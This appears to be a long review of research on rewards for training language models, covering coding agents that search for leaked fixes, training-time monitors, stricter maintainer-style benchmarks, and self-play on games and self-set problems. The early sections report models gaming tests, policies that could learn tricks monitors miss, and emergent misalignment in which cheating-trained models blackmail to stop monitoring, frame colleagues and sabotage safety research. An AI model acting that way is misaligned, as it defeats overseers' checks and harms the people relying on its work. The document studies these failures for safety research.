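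Gui gives no overall rate, but the models differed widely on the ten tasks from two of the projects, FFmpeg and LLVM. Two MiniMax models searched for answers on nine of the ten tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on six, and Kimi K2.7 on one. In total, 43 of the 80 model-task pairs contained at least one such search. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately as a baseline, had one such search across all 20 tasks. That search and Kimi's came from a task about a broken build system, where inspecting installed software is part of the job. No model searched on the two tasks that asked for a corrected email address and a missing file type, and more models tended to search on the harder tasks.

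Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, since a policy would have little reason to look for deleted fixes if looking had never been rewarded. But Gui trained no models, so the study can't rule out another source for the habit. Some searches may also have been innocent, as the build-system task shows. Gui also left out OpenAI's GPT models and the Qwen family.

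Because cleaning the environment doesn't remove the habit, the Qwen Team added a monitor to training. It reads the record of each attempt, including commands, files opened and network use, and reduces the reward for suspicious behaviour. After each stretch of training, another agent reviews recent attempts and adds any new tricks to the monitor's list. Across three benchmarks, training with the monitor rather than without it cut the share of attempts that passed after a flagged shortcut from 28.6% to 0.6%, and raised the share that passed without one from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so the monitor would seem to have made the model worse if judged by the tests alone.

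The true gain may be smaller, because the monitor also decides which passes count as honest. A policy trained against the monitor could learn tricks that the monitor misses, and those passes would count as honest. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested how well language models spot such tricks in 517 records of coding work, 249 of them honest. On a measure that penalises both missed tricks and false alarms, the best model scored 45% when it saw one record at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The records were synthetic and deliberately subtle, so ordinary shortcuts are probably easier to catch. Still, a monitor that compares the attempts in a group should do better than one that reads each alone, and many training methods already produce such groups.

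Developers can also search for leaks before training starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an agent used only to exploit each environment. The developers fixed the flaws it found and ran it again until it could no longer exploit any of them. They also added examples of good behaviour to an earlier stage of training. But when Gui tested MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model from the same series, it searched for answers on four of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Removing leaks stops a search from earning a reward, but it doesn't directly discourage searching.

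### Can any single reward be enough?

The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* argues that a reward for coding agents must be practical to compute at scale, faithful to what the user wants, and robust against exploitation by the policy being trained. It says most existing rewards meet only two of these requirements. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly robust, but they cover little of what the user wants. Language model judges are also easy to run at scale and can assess more of what the user wants, but a stronger policy learns to fool them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust, but there are far too few of them.

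The study supports this with experiments on other kinds of reward. For web pages, when judges examined the code or fixed screenshots, the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. A judge that examined a recording of the page in use, with buttons clicked and forms filled in, avoided this problem and produced a better policy. For everyday programming help, the Qwen Team extracted approval and complaints from engineers' conversations with a coding assistant. Only 3.5% of the engineers' follow-up messages were positive and 20% were negative, but a model trained using these signals scored 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

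An agent judged whole projects written from a description by writing and running its own tests. It picked the same best project from a small group as a full test suite did 67.4% of the time. When the Qwen Team gave it even more detailed instructions, agreement fell to 59.6%. Training on examples the agent selected gave a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number chosen at random. But training on all the available examples, about twice as many, gave 24.8, so the selection mainly saved computation.

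The Qwen Team concludes from this that no fixed reward can stay effective as the policy improves, and that developers must keep rebuilding the checker. The practical advice is well supported, since each of these rewards needed repairs, but the general claim is harder to support. *The Verification Horizon* appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly answer any non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. But a checker only has to be right about the patches that a policy submits for particular tasks, and a fixed checker might manage this for a narrow enough job. The study's description of tests as fairly robust also fits poorly with its own results, in which more than a quarter of unmonitored attempts passed after taking a shortcut.

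### Would a maintainer merge it?

Another response is to make the win condition stricter. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the question METR had put to its maintainers. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Introducing FrontierCode* how maintainers turned their standards into a list of criteria for each task. Some are *blockers*, which a patch must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0, and one that passes them all gets a weighted score for the other criteria it meets.

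Several of the criteria target the failures described above. To keep narrow tests from rejecting valid patches, a language model adapts the tests to the names and wording in the patch before they run. To limit unnecessary changes, a program checks which files the patch touched and how many lines it altered. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they must fail. In the calendar example, a new test that checks only 2024 would not count, because the old code already passes it. Before a task enters the benchmark, its creator tries to get a deliberately bad solution accepted and an unusual but good one rejected. Lu and colleagues report a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

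Stricter criteria also involve taste. One task asks for a single function that prints every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Many maintainers would agree with failing it, but that judgment is about future work, which tests of the current behaviour can't check.

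Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blockers per task than the previous version and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the same bug appears in two places and the bug report mentions only one, the agent should fix both. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. Kimi K3 fell further, from 44.2% to 17.7%, so the gap between them grew from 10 points to 28. This makes the benchmark more useful for distinguishing models, but it would make a poor training game for a weak policy, whose attempts might all fail some blocker and score 0.

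Developer time is a bigger obstacle to training on tasks like these. Each one took an open-source developer more than 40 hours, so 1,000 would take about 20 years of full-time work. The automatic parts of the method, such as running the agent's tests on the old code, are quick enough to add to ordinary training tasks. The maintainers' standard is also uncertain, since in METR's study they rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted.

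### Effects beyond the tests

A policy that learns to get round tests may do the same in other work. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a coding environment that records both whether the tests pass and whether the answer is mathematically correct, so any gap between the two reveals hacking. They found that a model could learn to hack before reinforcement learning began. If just 1% of the worked examples it learned from contained a hack, hacking reappeared in later training, which strengthened it and spread it to tasks outside the original environment. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) similarly uses a leaky grader to set the reward and a strict one only for monitoring. Developers could copy this with little effort by holding back a stricter set of tests.

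More seriously, a model rewarded for cheating may become worse in ways unrelated to code. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that models trained in coding environments with exploitable tests reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for broad bad behaviour that results from narrow training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises and partly replicates the work of MacDiarmid and colleagues.

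In their replication, Jose and Stastny trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that only a shortcut could pass, and gave the model hints about the shortcuts. By the end of training, the runs that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also tested the model in unrelated scenarios, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat but didn't rise in runs that never learned to, which suggests that the cheating caused the increase rather than the training in general. However, real training rarely rewards cheating this consistently, so we can't infer much from the experiment about how large the effect would be in practice.

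One remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt says that hacking is acceptable in this case. The idea is that the model then won't learn to treat its cheating as a sign of bad character. Jose and Stastny found that models trained this way misbehaved about as little as models that had never cheated, and MacDiarmid and colleagues had found it the most reliable of the remedies they tried. But in another replication, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no benefit, so whether the method works may depend on the model or the set-up.

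Jose and Stastny tried to teach Llama the same lesson in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find faults. The model came to describe hacking favourably, and kept doing so when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than a model trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

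Teaching a model good principles first also gave limited protection. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations, then trained it in coding environments that rewarded gaming. Without the constitution, the model's hacking rate on one set of impossible programming problems rose from 3% to 38%. Models trained on the constitution also learned to hack, even when the later training still rewarded them for following it, and monitors caught fewer of their hacks on some tasks. They still hacked less than the original model on short writing tasks unlike those in training.

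Even where inoculation prompting works, the policy still cheats instead of learning to program. Jose and Stastny also trained models on the same problems with the loopholes closed, and those models neither learned to cheat nor became more misaligned.

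## Can secret words and board games pick a winner, and does winning carry over?

Answer keys and test suites take work to prepare, and both are often wrong. A game with an opponent needs neither, because a program can apply the rules to determine who won each match. But most designers want training on games to produce *transfer*, meaning improvement on tasks outside the training, and that is harder than picking a winner. Several studies report large gains on reasoning tests after training on games, but in those that also trained the same model on something else for comparison, the other training usually produced most of the same gains.

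### A secret word and two players

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models on the game Adversarial Taboo. An attacker who has been given a secret word talks for up to five turns with a defender who hasn't. The attacker tries to get the defender to say the word without realising that it matters, but must not say it first. The defender tries to work out the word and can end the match at any time by saying "I know the word!" and naming it.

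The attacker wins if the defender says the word in ordinary conversation or announces a wrong guess. The defender wins by announcing the right word. If neither player has won when the turns run out, the match is a tie.

In one match, the secret word was "demand". The attacker asked what first came to mind about the economy, and the defender said employment. The attacker then asked what drives the need for certain jobs. The defender answered that the demand for goods and services does, and lost by saying the word. It would have won if it had announced "demand" as a guess.

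A wrong guess has to lose the game, because otherwise the defender could announce a new word every turn at no risk. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A defender whose guess is right with probability p has an expected score of 2p − 1 if it announces the guess. If the alternative is a certain tie, guessing is better only when p is above one half. If the defender would otherwise slip and lose with probability s, the threshold falls to (1 − s)/2. At s = 0.4, guessing is better once p is above 0.3. The defender therefore has to judge how likely its guess is to be right, and a skilful attacker can force it to guess early.

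A program settles each match by searching for strings. It lists each secret word's plural and its forms with endings such as "-ed" and "-ing", looks for these in the defender's ordinary statements, and then checks any announced guess. It also searches the attacker's messages, since the attacker is not allowed to use the word. A similar check can settle games about a hidden spy.

The search is fast, but some of its results are odd. In a match where the secret word was "vaccine", the defender said "vaccination", which many people would count as a slip. The program let the match continue, and the defender won on the next turn. The search also doesn't show whether the attacker caused a slip. One of the secret words was "another", which a defender could easily say by chance.

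### Training on the winner's moves

Let R be 1 if the attacker wins, −1 if the defender wins and 0 for a tie. If μ is the attacker's strategy and ν the defender's, Cheng and colleagues write the aim of training as:

max over μ, min over ν, of E[R]

The attacker tries to raise the expected value of R and the defender tries to lower it, which makes the game zero-sum. One model trains by self-play, following different instructions in each role.

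The smaller of the two models, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, couldn't follow the rules reliably at first, so Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 play matches against itself using 30,000 secret words and trained LLaMA to imitate the winner's moves. LLaMA then played itself once for each of about 50,000 words and learned from the winner's moves, whether the winner was the attacker or the defender. They threw away the losers' moves because penalising them made training unstable and could damage the model's general use of language. They ran three such rounds, about 150,000 matches in all, and no person had to judge any of them.

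They also mixed in ordinary fine-tuning data, instructions with written responses, to keep the model from forgetting other tasks. That data can raise test scores by itself, so the study needed a comparison model that received it after the imitation stage but never played against itself. The table gives each version's geometric mean across eight benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice reasoning tests.

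| Training given to LLaMA-2-7B | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 49.17 |
| Imitation of GPT-4 at Taboo | 50.22 |
| Imitation, then ordinary fine-tuning | 51.20 |
| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.58 |
| Imitation of GPT-4 at Twenty Questions | 46.43 |
| The same, then self-play at Twenty Questions | 47.79 |

The full method gained 3.41 points, of which imitation and ordinary fine-tuning account for 2.03. The remaining 1.38 may overstate the effect of self-play, because the later rounds added more ordinary data as well as more matches. Cheng and colleagues compare the fine-tuned model with the model after one round of self-play, which scored only 0.49 points higher.

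Cheng and colleagues argue that conflict between the players is important, but the results are too mixed to establish that a game needs an adversary. The low scores for Twenty Questions seem to support their argument, since the game is cooperative: one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions to identify it. But the score fell during imitation, before self-play began. Self-play then raised it by 1.36 points, nearly as much as the 1.47 points that the first round of Taboo added. In a second cooperative game, about guessing a city, self-play lowered the score by 0.68, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the game's narrow range of topics.

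The model did get better at Taboo itself, winning more often against GPT-4 after each round, and its defenders became harder for its attackers to beat. Matches and messages also got shorter, which a designer hoping for long chains of inference would not want. The scoring encourages shorter matches because it divides a fixed reward among the turns of a match, so each turn earns more when there are fewer.

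Cheng and colleagues didn't study whether the players had learned to bluff or cheat, but they warn developers to check. An attacker wins by misleading its opponent, and the string search rewards clever and deceptive questions equally.

### Three small games and a baseline for each seat

In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu and colleagues replaced the word game with three games that a program can score exactly: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in a chip, gets one card, and can then bet one more chip. In Simple Negotiation, players trade resources that each of them values differently. The model writes out its reasoning before every move, but only the result of the match determines its reward.

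Many games favour one side, which makes self-play hard to train. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe averages a reward of +0.3, so the second averages −0.3. A single baseline for both players would always be zero, since their rewards cancel out. Training would then tend to reinforce the first player's moves and discourage the second player's, however well either played. These effects cancel out over enough matches, but they add a lot of noise to any one batch.

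Liu and colleagues keep a separate baseline for each role in each game. After every match, they update it to 0.95 times the old baseline plus 0.05 times the latest reward. In the example, a win now gives the first player a push of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the second player a push of 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, because the second player's win was less expected.

Without these baselines, the model stopped reasoning in writing. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to just a move, such as "bet". Its score on maths tests fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. With separate baselines, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and test scores rose. As with an answer matcher, the reward did not directly protect the written reasoning, the part that might help with mathematics.

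With the baselines in place, self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, from 34.0 to 44.5 across eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained a copy to imitate 25,000 winning games by a much larger Qwen model, and it averaged 39.7. Self-play beat imitation on all eight tests, although none of the games contained a maths problem.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the games teach habits of thought that also work in mathematics. A poker player who holds the jack and faces a bet will lose two chips by calling and one by folding, so a model that compares the two will fold. They used GPT-4.1 to look for such habits in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. The habits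 became more common as maths scores rose, which fits the explanation, but the same would happen if training simply made the model write more orderly answers.

The opponent seemed to matter too. When the model trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than in self-play. Liu and colleagues think it learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. In self-play, its win rate against a recent copy of itself stayed near 50%, so the matches never became easy.

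Other results in the study suggest that the games were partly drawing out abilities the model already had. In Pig Dice, one of the test games, players decide whether to keep rolling a die or bank their points. The model won 0.2% of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash before training and 97.6% after training on tic-tac-toe alone. Tic-tac-toe has no dice and no points to bank, so it is hard to see how training on it could have taught the strategy. An instruction-tuned model, trained to follow requests but not on these games, also won 97.6%.

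Qwen3-4B-Base is a *base model*, meaning it was trained mainly to predict text. Such models often fail to give a usable answer even when they could work one out. Before it was trained on games, Qwen3-4B-Base did worse at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a player that moved at random. Learning to finish its reasoning and give a legal move would therefore improve its results in almost any game, and probably on maths tests too.

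Models that had already learned to do this gained much less. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved by 2.0 points, and a Qwen model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved by 1.4. Self-play still did better than imitating expert games, which lowered the Qwen model's score by 2.1 points. But the 10.5-point gain is weak evidence of how games would affect a model that can already reason.

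### Games that a model writes

Three games is a small training set, and writing more by hand takes time, so *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had a language model invent new ones. Each game starts from one of three templates, based on the three games in *SPIRAL*. The model fills in a few small functions, such as those that decide which moves are legal or whose hand is stronger. Fixed code in the template handles turns, hidden cards and rewards, because a model that writes both the rules and the scoring code could easily produce a game that rewards the wrong player.

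In one of the resulting games, both players place the same mark on a grid, and whoever completes a line loses. In another, the hand with the higher middle card wins. The model proposed 80 games, and 26 passed the checks. Counting the three originals and variations in rules, board size and notation, there are 336 versions.

Fixing the reward code prevents some errors, but a function can still return the wrong winner. A second model from a different family therefore programs the game again from the same written rules, without seeing the first version. A test program plays identical moves through both versions and rejects the game if the results ever differ.

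Li and colleagues tested their checks by planting 30 defects in the three original games. The checks caught all of them, but only the second implementation revealed when a defect swapped winner and loser throughout a game. A game with this defect would train a policy to lose, even though it still ends on time, punishes illegal moves and has rewards that add up to zero.

Two models can still misread the rules in the same way. Li and colleagues compared ten of the accepted games with their rules by hand and found that eight matched exactly. Of the other two, one rounded scores to whole numbers, which changed the winner in 12 of 20,000 random cases, and the other added an ending that the written rules did not specify. These errors are small compared with the faults in many maths and coding benchmarks.

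With 336 versions, the model plays each one only a few times, so a running average for each role is no longer a reliable baseline. Li and colleagues combine the results of other recent matches in the same game and role with a prediction based on the game's rules and size. If K other matches averaged y and the prediction is m, the baseline is:

b = (K × y + κ × m) / (K + κ)

The constant κ sets how much weight the prediction gets, and Li and colleagues use 4. If four other matches averaged 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the average and the prediction count equally, so the baseline is 0.3. The method also subtracts an estimate of how strong the player's position was before each move, so a player gets less credit for winning from an already good position.

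### How much of the gain comes from games?

Li and colleagues first trained their model to imitate the reasoning and moves of a larger Qwen model playing the games against itself, then trained it on its own self-play. They also trained a copy of their model on the Qwen model's solutions to problems in logic, spatial reasoning and competition mathematics, using the same amount of text. The table gives the average score across 13 reasoning tests.

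| Model | At the start | After copying non-game solutions | After copying game play | After self-play as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

The whole procedure raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 19.4 points. Copying non-game solutions alone gained 15.3 points (79%), so most of the improvement didn't depend on games. Copying games instead added 1.7 points (9%), and self-play added the remaining 2.4 (12%).

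Only the 1.7 points come from a fair comparison between games and other material. Self-play was a second stage of training, which the copy trained on non-game problems didn't get. A second stage of reinforcement learning on maths problems, scored with an answer matcher, might have added as much as self-play did. The gain from self-play also depended heavily on the baseline. When Li and colleagues used the baseline from *SPIRAL* on the same games, self-play raised the score by only 0.2 points.

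The game-specific part was larger for Qwen3-8B-Base and GLM-4-9B, at 3.1 and 3.3 points. For Mistral-Nemo it was negative, because copying games left the model 5.8 points behind the version trained on other problems, and self-play recovered less than a point of that gap.

Another test suggests that the teacher's reasoning is what helps. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning and had Qwen3-4B-Base copy only the moves, its score fell to 28.8, far below where it began. Training on about 1,000 recorded trajectories was enough to raise the average to 62.3, and adding more brought almost no further gain. It seems more likely that the model learned to apply what it already knew in the teacher's step-by-step manner than that it learned much new mathematics from 1,000 records of card and board games.

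The maths results are harder to explain this way. Competition maths made up 43% of the non-game material, and the games included none, yet the copy trained on games scored higher on maths tests, 45.7 to 40.6. Li and colleagues point out that some of the new games require arithmetic, such as adding up cards to get close to a target. That could explain why these games beat the original three by 6.1 points on maths.

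Games also have a practical advantage that the averages don't reflect. Li and colleagues took the non-game problems from eight datasets with known answers and used those answers to discard wrong solutions. The games needed no stored answers, and a model can write more of them on demand. Even if games teach nothing that other problems don't, a source of training tasks that is about as good and needs no annotation would still be useful.

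### A win can also reward a trick

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) raise an objection that applies to all of these games. A player can win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, or by listing the cases and working out the expected value of each. The second method would help with a maths problem and the first would not, but both earn the same reward. If the shortcut wins just as often, training on the result does not favour the method that transfers.

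Their solution is to have GPT-4 read a sample of the matches and score the reasoning. It gives each one a transfer score φ between 0 and 1, based on how abstract and well structured the reasoning is and whether it relies on general principles. A second score, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens and adapts over the match. If A is the usual push from the result, the new push is:

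A × φ + 0.2 × ψ

A win by a pure trick has φ = 0, so the result no longer reinforces the trick. But after a loss, the formula can penalise good general reasoning more than a trick. If A is −1, a player who reasoned in general terms (φ = 1, ψ = 1) gets −0.8, while a player who relied on a trick and never adapted (φ = 0, ψ = −1) gets only −0.2. The model learns less from tricks, but φ doesn't directly favour abstract reasoning unless that reasoning also wins more than expected.

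Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the three games from *SPIRAL* and report better results than *SPIRAL* on mathematics, general reasoning and code. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 10% to 20%, which is only three more correct answers because the contest has 30 questions. On MATH-500, a larger and more reliable test, the model scored 76%, 5 points above a model trained with *SPIRAL*'s method.

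*STRATAGEM* also reports a new run of *SPIRAL*, using the official code, which scored 45% on AMC-23, a set of 40 American competition problems. The untrained model scored 50%. Liu and colleagues had reported a rise on that test from 42.4% to 61.6%, averaged over 32 attempts at each question. The scores in *STRATAGEM* look like single attempts, and on 40 questions a single attempt has a standard error of about 8 points. The new run therefore isn't strong evidence that *SPIRAL* fails, but it suggests that the original gain may not be easy to reproduce.

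The scoring adds only about $100 to a training run, because GPT-4 scores just some of the matches. The bigger drawback is that the reward no longer depends only on the rules of the game. A policy could learn to mention Bayes' theorem and expected value because GPT-4 gives higher scores to those phrases, while still choosing its moves by a trick. Five human experts also rated the trained model's reasoning as more abstract, but they were judging the same quality that training had rewarded, so their ratings can't rule out this problem.

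### Transfer to puzzles, but not clearly to mathematics or code

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) compared games with other training more directly in *GLYPHBENCH*. In their single-player games, the player sees a grid of text symbols and chooses moves to get through a maze, survive in a dungeon or steer a snake. The researchers trained one copy of a newer small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 of these games, another on 100 maths problems and a third on 100 programming problems, using the same learning method and number of attempts per update.

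All four versions then answered 3,100 questions from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that includes algebra, geometry, graphs and small games. The untrained model got 56.04% right, the model trained on code 58.98%, the one trained on maths 62.29% and the one trained on games 63.48%. Maths training added 6.25 points, which is 84% of the 7.44 points that games training added. The 1.19-point lead of games over maths has a 95% interval of 0.38 to 2.02, so it is probably real for these models on this kind of question.

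The game-trained model's lead depended on how long answers could be. These scores allowed up to about 32,000 tokens per answer. With limits of 2,000 and 8,000, the maths-trained model did better, and at 16,000 the difference was too small to show which was better. The comparison may also have put maths training at a disadvantage. It used a fixed set of 100 maths problems, and the model's reward on them soon levelled off, while the games produced new layouts throughout training. A game can also run for hundreds of moves, so the same number of attempts can give the model far more experience.

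Some of the gain may have come from the model finishing more of its answers within the length limit. Before training, 22.55% of its answers hit the limit. After training on games, 6.54% did, and the average answer was about a third shorter. A model that finishes more answers will get more questions right even if its reasoning is no better. Maths and code training also made answers less likely to hit the limit, so this can't account for the whole difference between the versions.

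On tasks less like the games, the benefit mostly disappeared. The score on 183 competition maths problems went from 78.55% to 78.42%. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs, it fell from 9.60% to 7.20%, and on part of SWE-bench Pro it rose from 7.99% to 8.85%. These changes are too small to establish a gain or a loss. Training on games seems to have helped with short, self-contained puzzles, including ones that weren't games, but not clearly with harder mathematics or real programming.

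This differs from the large maths gains in *SPIRAL* and *GAMESMITH*, probably in part because the models started at different levels. Qwen3.5-4B already solved more than three-quarters of the competition problems, while Qwen3-4B-Base solved fewer than one in ten problems from recent AIME contests. If games mainly teach a model to use what it knows, they should help most when the model has a lot of unused ability.

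### Separating a learned skill from one drawn out

Training can raise a score by teaching the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. It can also make the model succeed more often at problems it could already solve but usually got wrong, perhaps because it rambled or gave its answer in the wrong form. Both improvements are useful, but the second stops once the model reliably solves the problems it is able to solve. A designer who expects games to keep improving the model therefore needs to know which one is happening.

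Some Qwen models improve at maths even under random rewards, so training on games needs the same two controls as training on maths problems. The first would choose each winner by coin toss, and any gain that remained couldn't be evidence that winning taught a skill. Liu and colleagues trained a model against opponents that moved at random, and they take the collapse in its performance as evidence that arbitrary rewards are not enough. But a player can beat a random opponent by playing well, so those rewards weren't arbitrary. The collapse also shows little about what would have happened in a stable run.

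The second control would reward format alone, so a copy would earn its reward just for finishing each turn with a legal move. This would be a particularly good test of the Pig Dice result, where training on an unrelated game raised the win rate from almost nothing to nearly 100%.

The starting model should also get many attempts at each test problem. If it solves nearly everything that the trained model solves on the first try, training has mostly made existing solutions more frequent. Even a few attempts can change a comparison. In *GLYPHBENCH*, the model trained on games was ahead of the one trained on maths when each answer counted separately. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, the maths-trained model was slightly ahead, 74.74% to 74.19%, a gap within the margin of error. The limit on each attempt must be high enough for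 the models to finish, or the test will again measure how well they stay within it.

A game that teaches a particular skill should help most on problems that need that skill. If poker teaches a model to calculate expected values, it should help more with probability than with geometry, and it should help with probability more than tic-tac-toe does. In *SPIRAL*, training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4, and adding the other two games raised it by only another 1.1 points. Breaking those scores down by the type of reasoning each problem needs would show whether poker taught something specific or just made the model better at answering questions in general.

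For self-play, the most important missing comparison is a second stage of training without games. Li and colleagues could take the copy that scored 60.8 after learning from non-game problems and give it as much reinforcement learning on maths and logic as the other model got on games, using the answer matcher for rewards. Each version would need several training runs with different random seeds, because the differences are only a few points. Creus Castanyer and colleagues, for example, trained each version once, so their margins of error cover the choice of test questions but not the variation between training runs.

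## How is a win decided when a model sets its own problems?

A model can play a board game endlessly, but every match exercises the same few rules. If the model wrote its own maths questions or programs, its practice could be both endless and varied. In this form of self-play, a *proposer* sets a problem and a *solver* attempts it. Often a single model plays both roles under different instructions.

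A game in which a model sets its own problems needs two win conditions. The solver wins by giving the right answer, so the game needs another source of correct answers if no person has written them. The proposer wins by setting a useful problem, and designers usually judge usefulness by how often the solver succeeds.

### Rewarding a useful problem

If the proposer simply earned a point for every failure, impossible problems would pay best. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoid this by paying nothing at either extreme. If p is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is:

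0 if p = 0 or p = 1, and 1 − p otherwise

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time:

1 − 2 × |p − ½|

| Attempts that succeed | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero | Proposer's reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The problem setter should get zero reward when the solver always succeeds or always fails, because the solver learns nothing when all its attempts score the same. Huang and colleagues justify setting the peak reward at a 50% success rate with a lower bound on how far the solver still is from its best policy. The bound is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate, so it is largest at 50%.

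In practice, the Absolute Zero formula doesn't favour barely solvable problems, though it appears to, because the solver gets a limited number of tries. A problem with a 2% chance of success on each try will usually go unsolved and earn nothing. With eight tries, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, where p is now the true chance of success on each try. The expected reward is 0.13 when p is 2% and peaks at 0.65 when p is about 26%.

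### Running code to get the answer

In Absolute Zero, the proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. If the program doubles a number and adds 3, and the input is 7, Python returns 17. The solver may have to predict the 17 or find an input that produces it. In another type of task, the solver gets half of a set of input-output pairs with a short description, and has to write a program that also fits the hidden half.

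The proposer only has to write a program that works, and doesn't need the answer to its own problem. The software runs each program twice and rejects it if it fails or gives two different outputs.

Absolute Zero (Zhao et al.) raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on code and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Maths improved most, by 15.2 points, although every training task was about a program. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6, but it started from the general version of Qwen. Absolute Zero reached only 46.8 when it started from that version. Llama 3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points from Absolute Zero, compared with 4.5 from training on human-written maths problems.

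The loop stalls when the proposer runs out of suitable problems. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base in a similar loop where the only task was to predict a program's output. The model improved quickly for the first 160 steps. From then until step 440 it reused old problems and improved more slowly, and after that it stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of new proposals entered the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to problems of the wrong difficulty, so admitting more broken programs would not have helped.

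### Letting the solver vote

R-Zero trains two separate models, a proposer and a solver, which start as copies of each other. The proposer writes maths questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. With no Python to check the answers, R-Zero uses the most common one as the key. A question enters the training set only if three to seven of the ten answers match the key. The solver then earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the key.

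The p in R-Zero's formula therefore measures agreement among the solver's answers, which can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, but five of the solver's ten answers are 12 and only three are 15. The vote makes 12 the answer key. Since p is 0.5, the proposer earns the full reward, and the question passes the filter. Training then reinforces 12 and discourages 15, as it did with the wrong answer keys in Zhu and Kang's experiments.

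By a later round, the solver may answer 12 to such questions eight times in ten. The filter now rejects these questions as too easy, so they do no further harm, but the solver keeps the mistake and nothing in the loop can reveal it.

Even so, the vote was right often enough for the solver to improve at first. Over three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven maths tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1. When Huang and colleagues left the proposer untrained, the solver reached 45.0, so most of the gain depended on training the proposer. In the fourth round, the score fell to 46.5.

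The answer keys became much less accurate as the questions got harder. With GPT-4o's answers as the standard, 79% of the keys were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. On a different sample, with Gemini's answers as the standard, the figures for the first four rounds were 71%, 56%, 49% and 42%.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong answer keys are the main cause of the drop in performance. They point out that their smallest model began to decline when 71% of its keys were right, while the 4B model kept improving until only 49% were. But the small model's first decline was just 0.2 points. Its larger fall, of 2.1 points, came in the third round, when about half its keys were wrong. Wrong keys therefore seem to matter more than Huang and colleagues suggest, though this doesn't explain why the 4B model was still improving at a similar error rate.

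Repetition may also contribute. *R-Diverse*, a 2026 conference paper, found that R-Zero's questions look varied but often require nearly identical reasoning. R-Zero penalises similar questions only within a batch, so the proposer can return to old patterns in later rounds. Some loops keep improving for longer. *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to models that read images, reports that average accuracy was still rising after five rounds.

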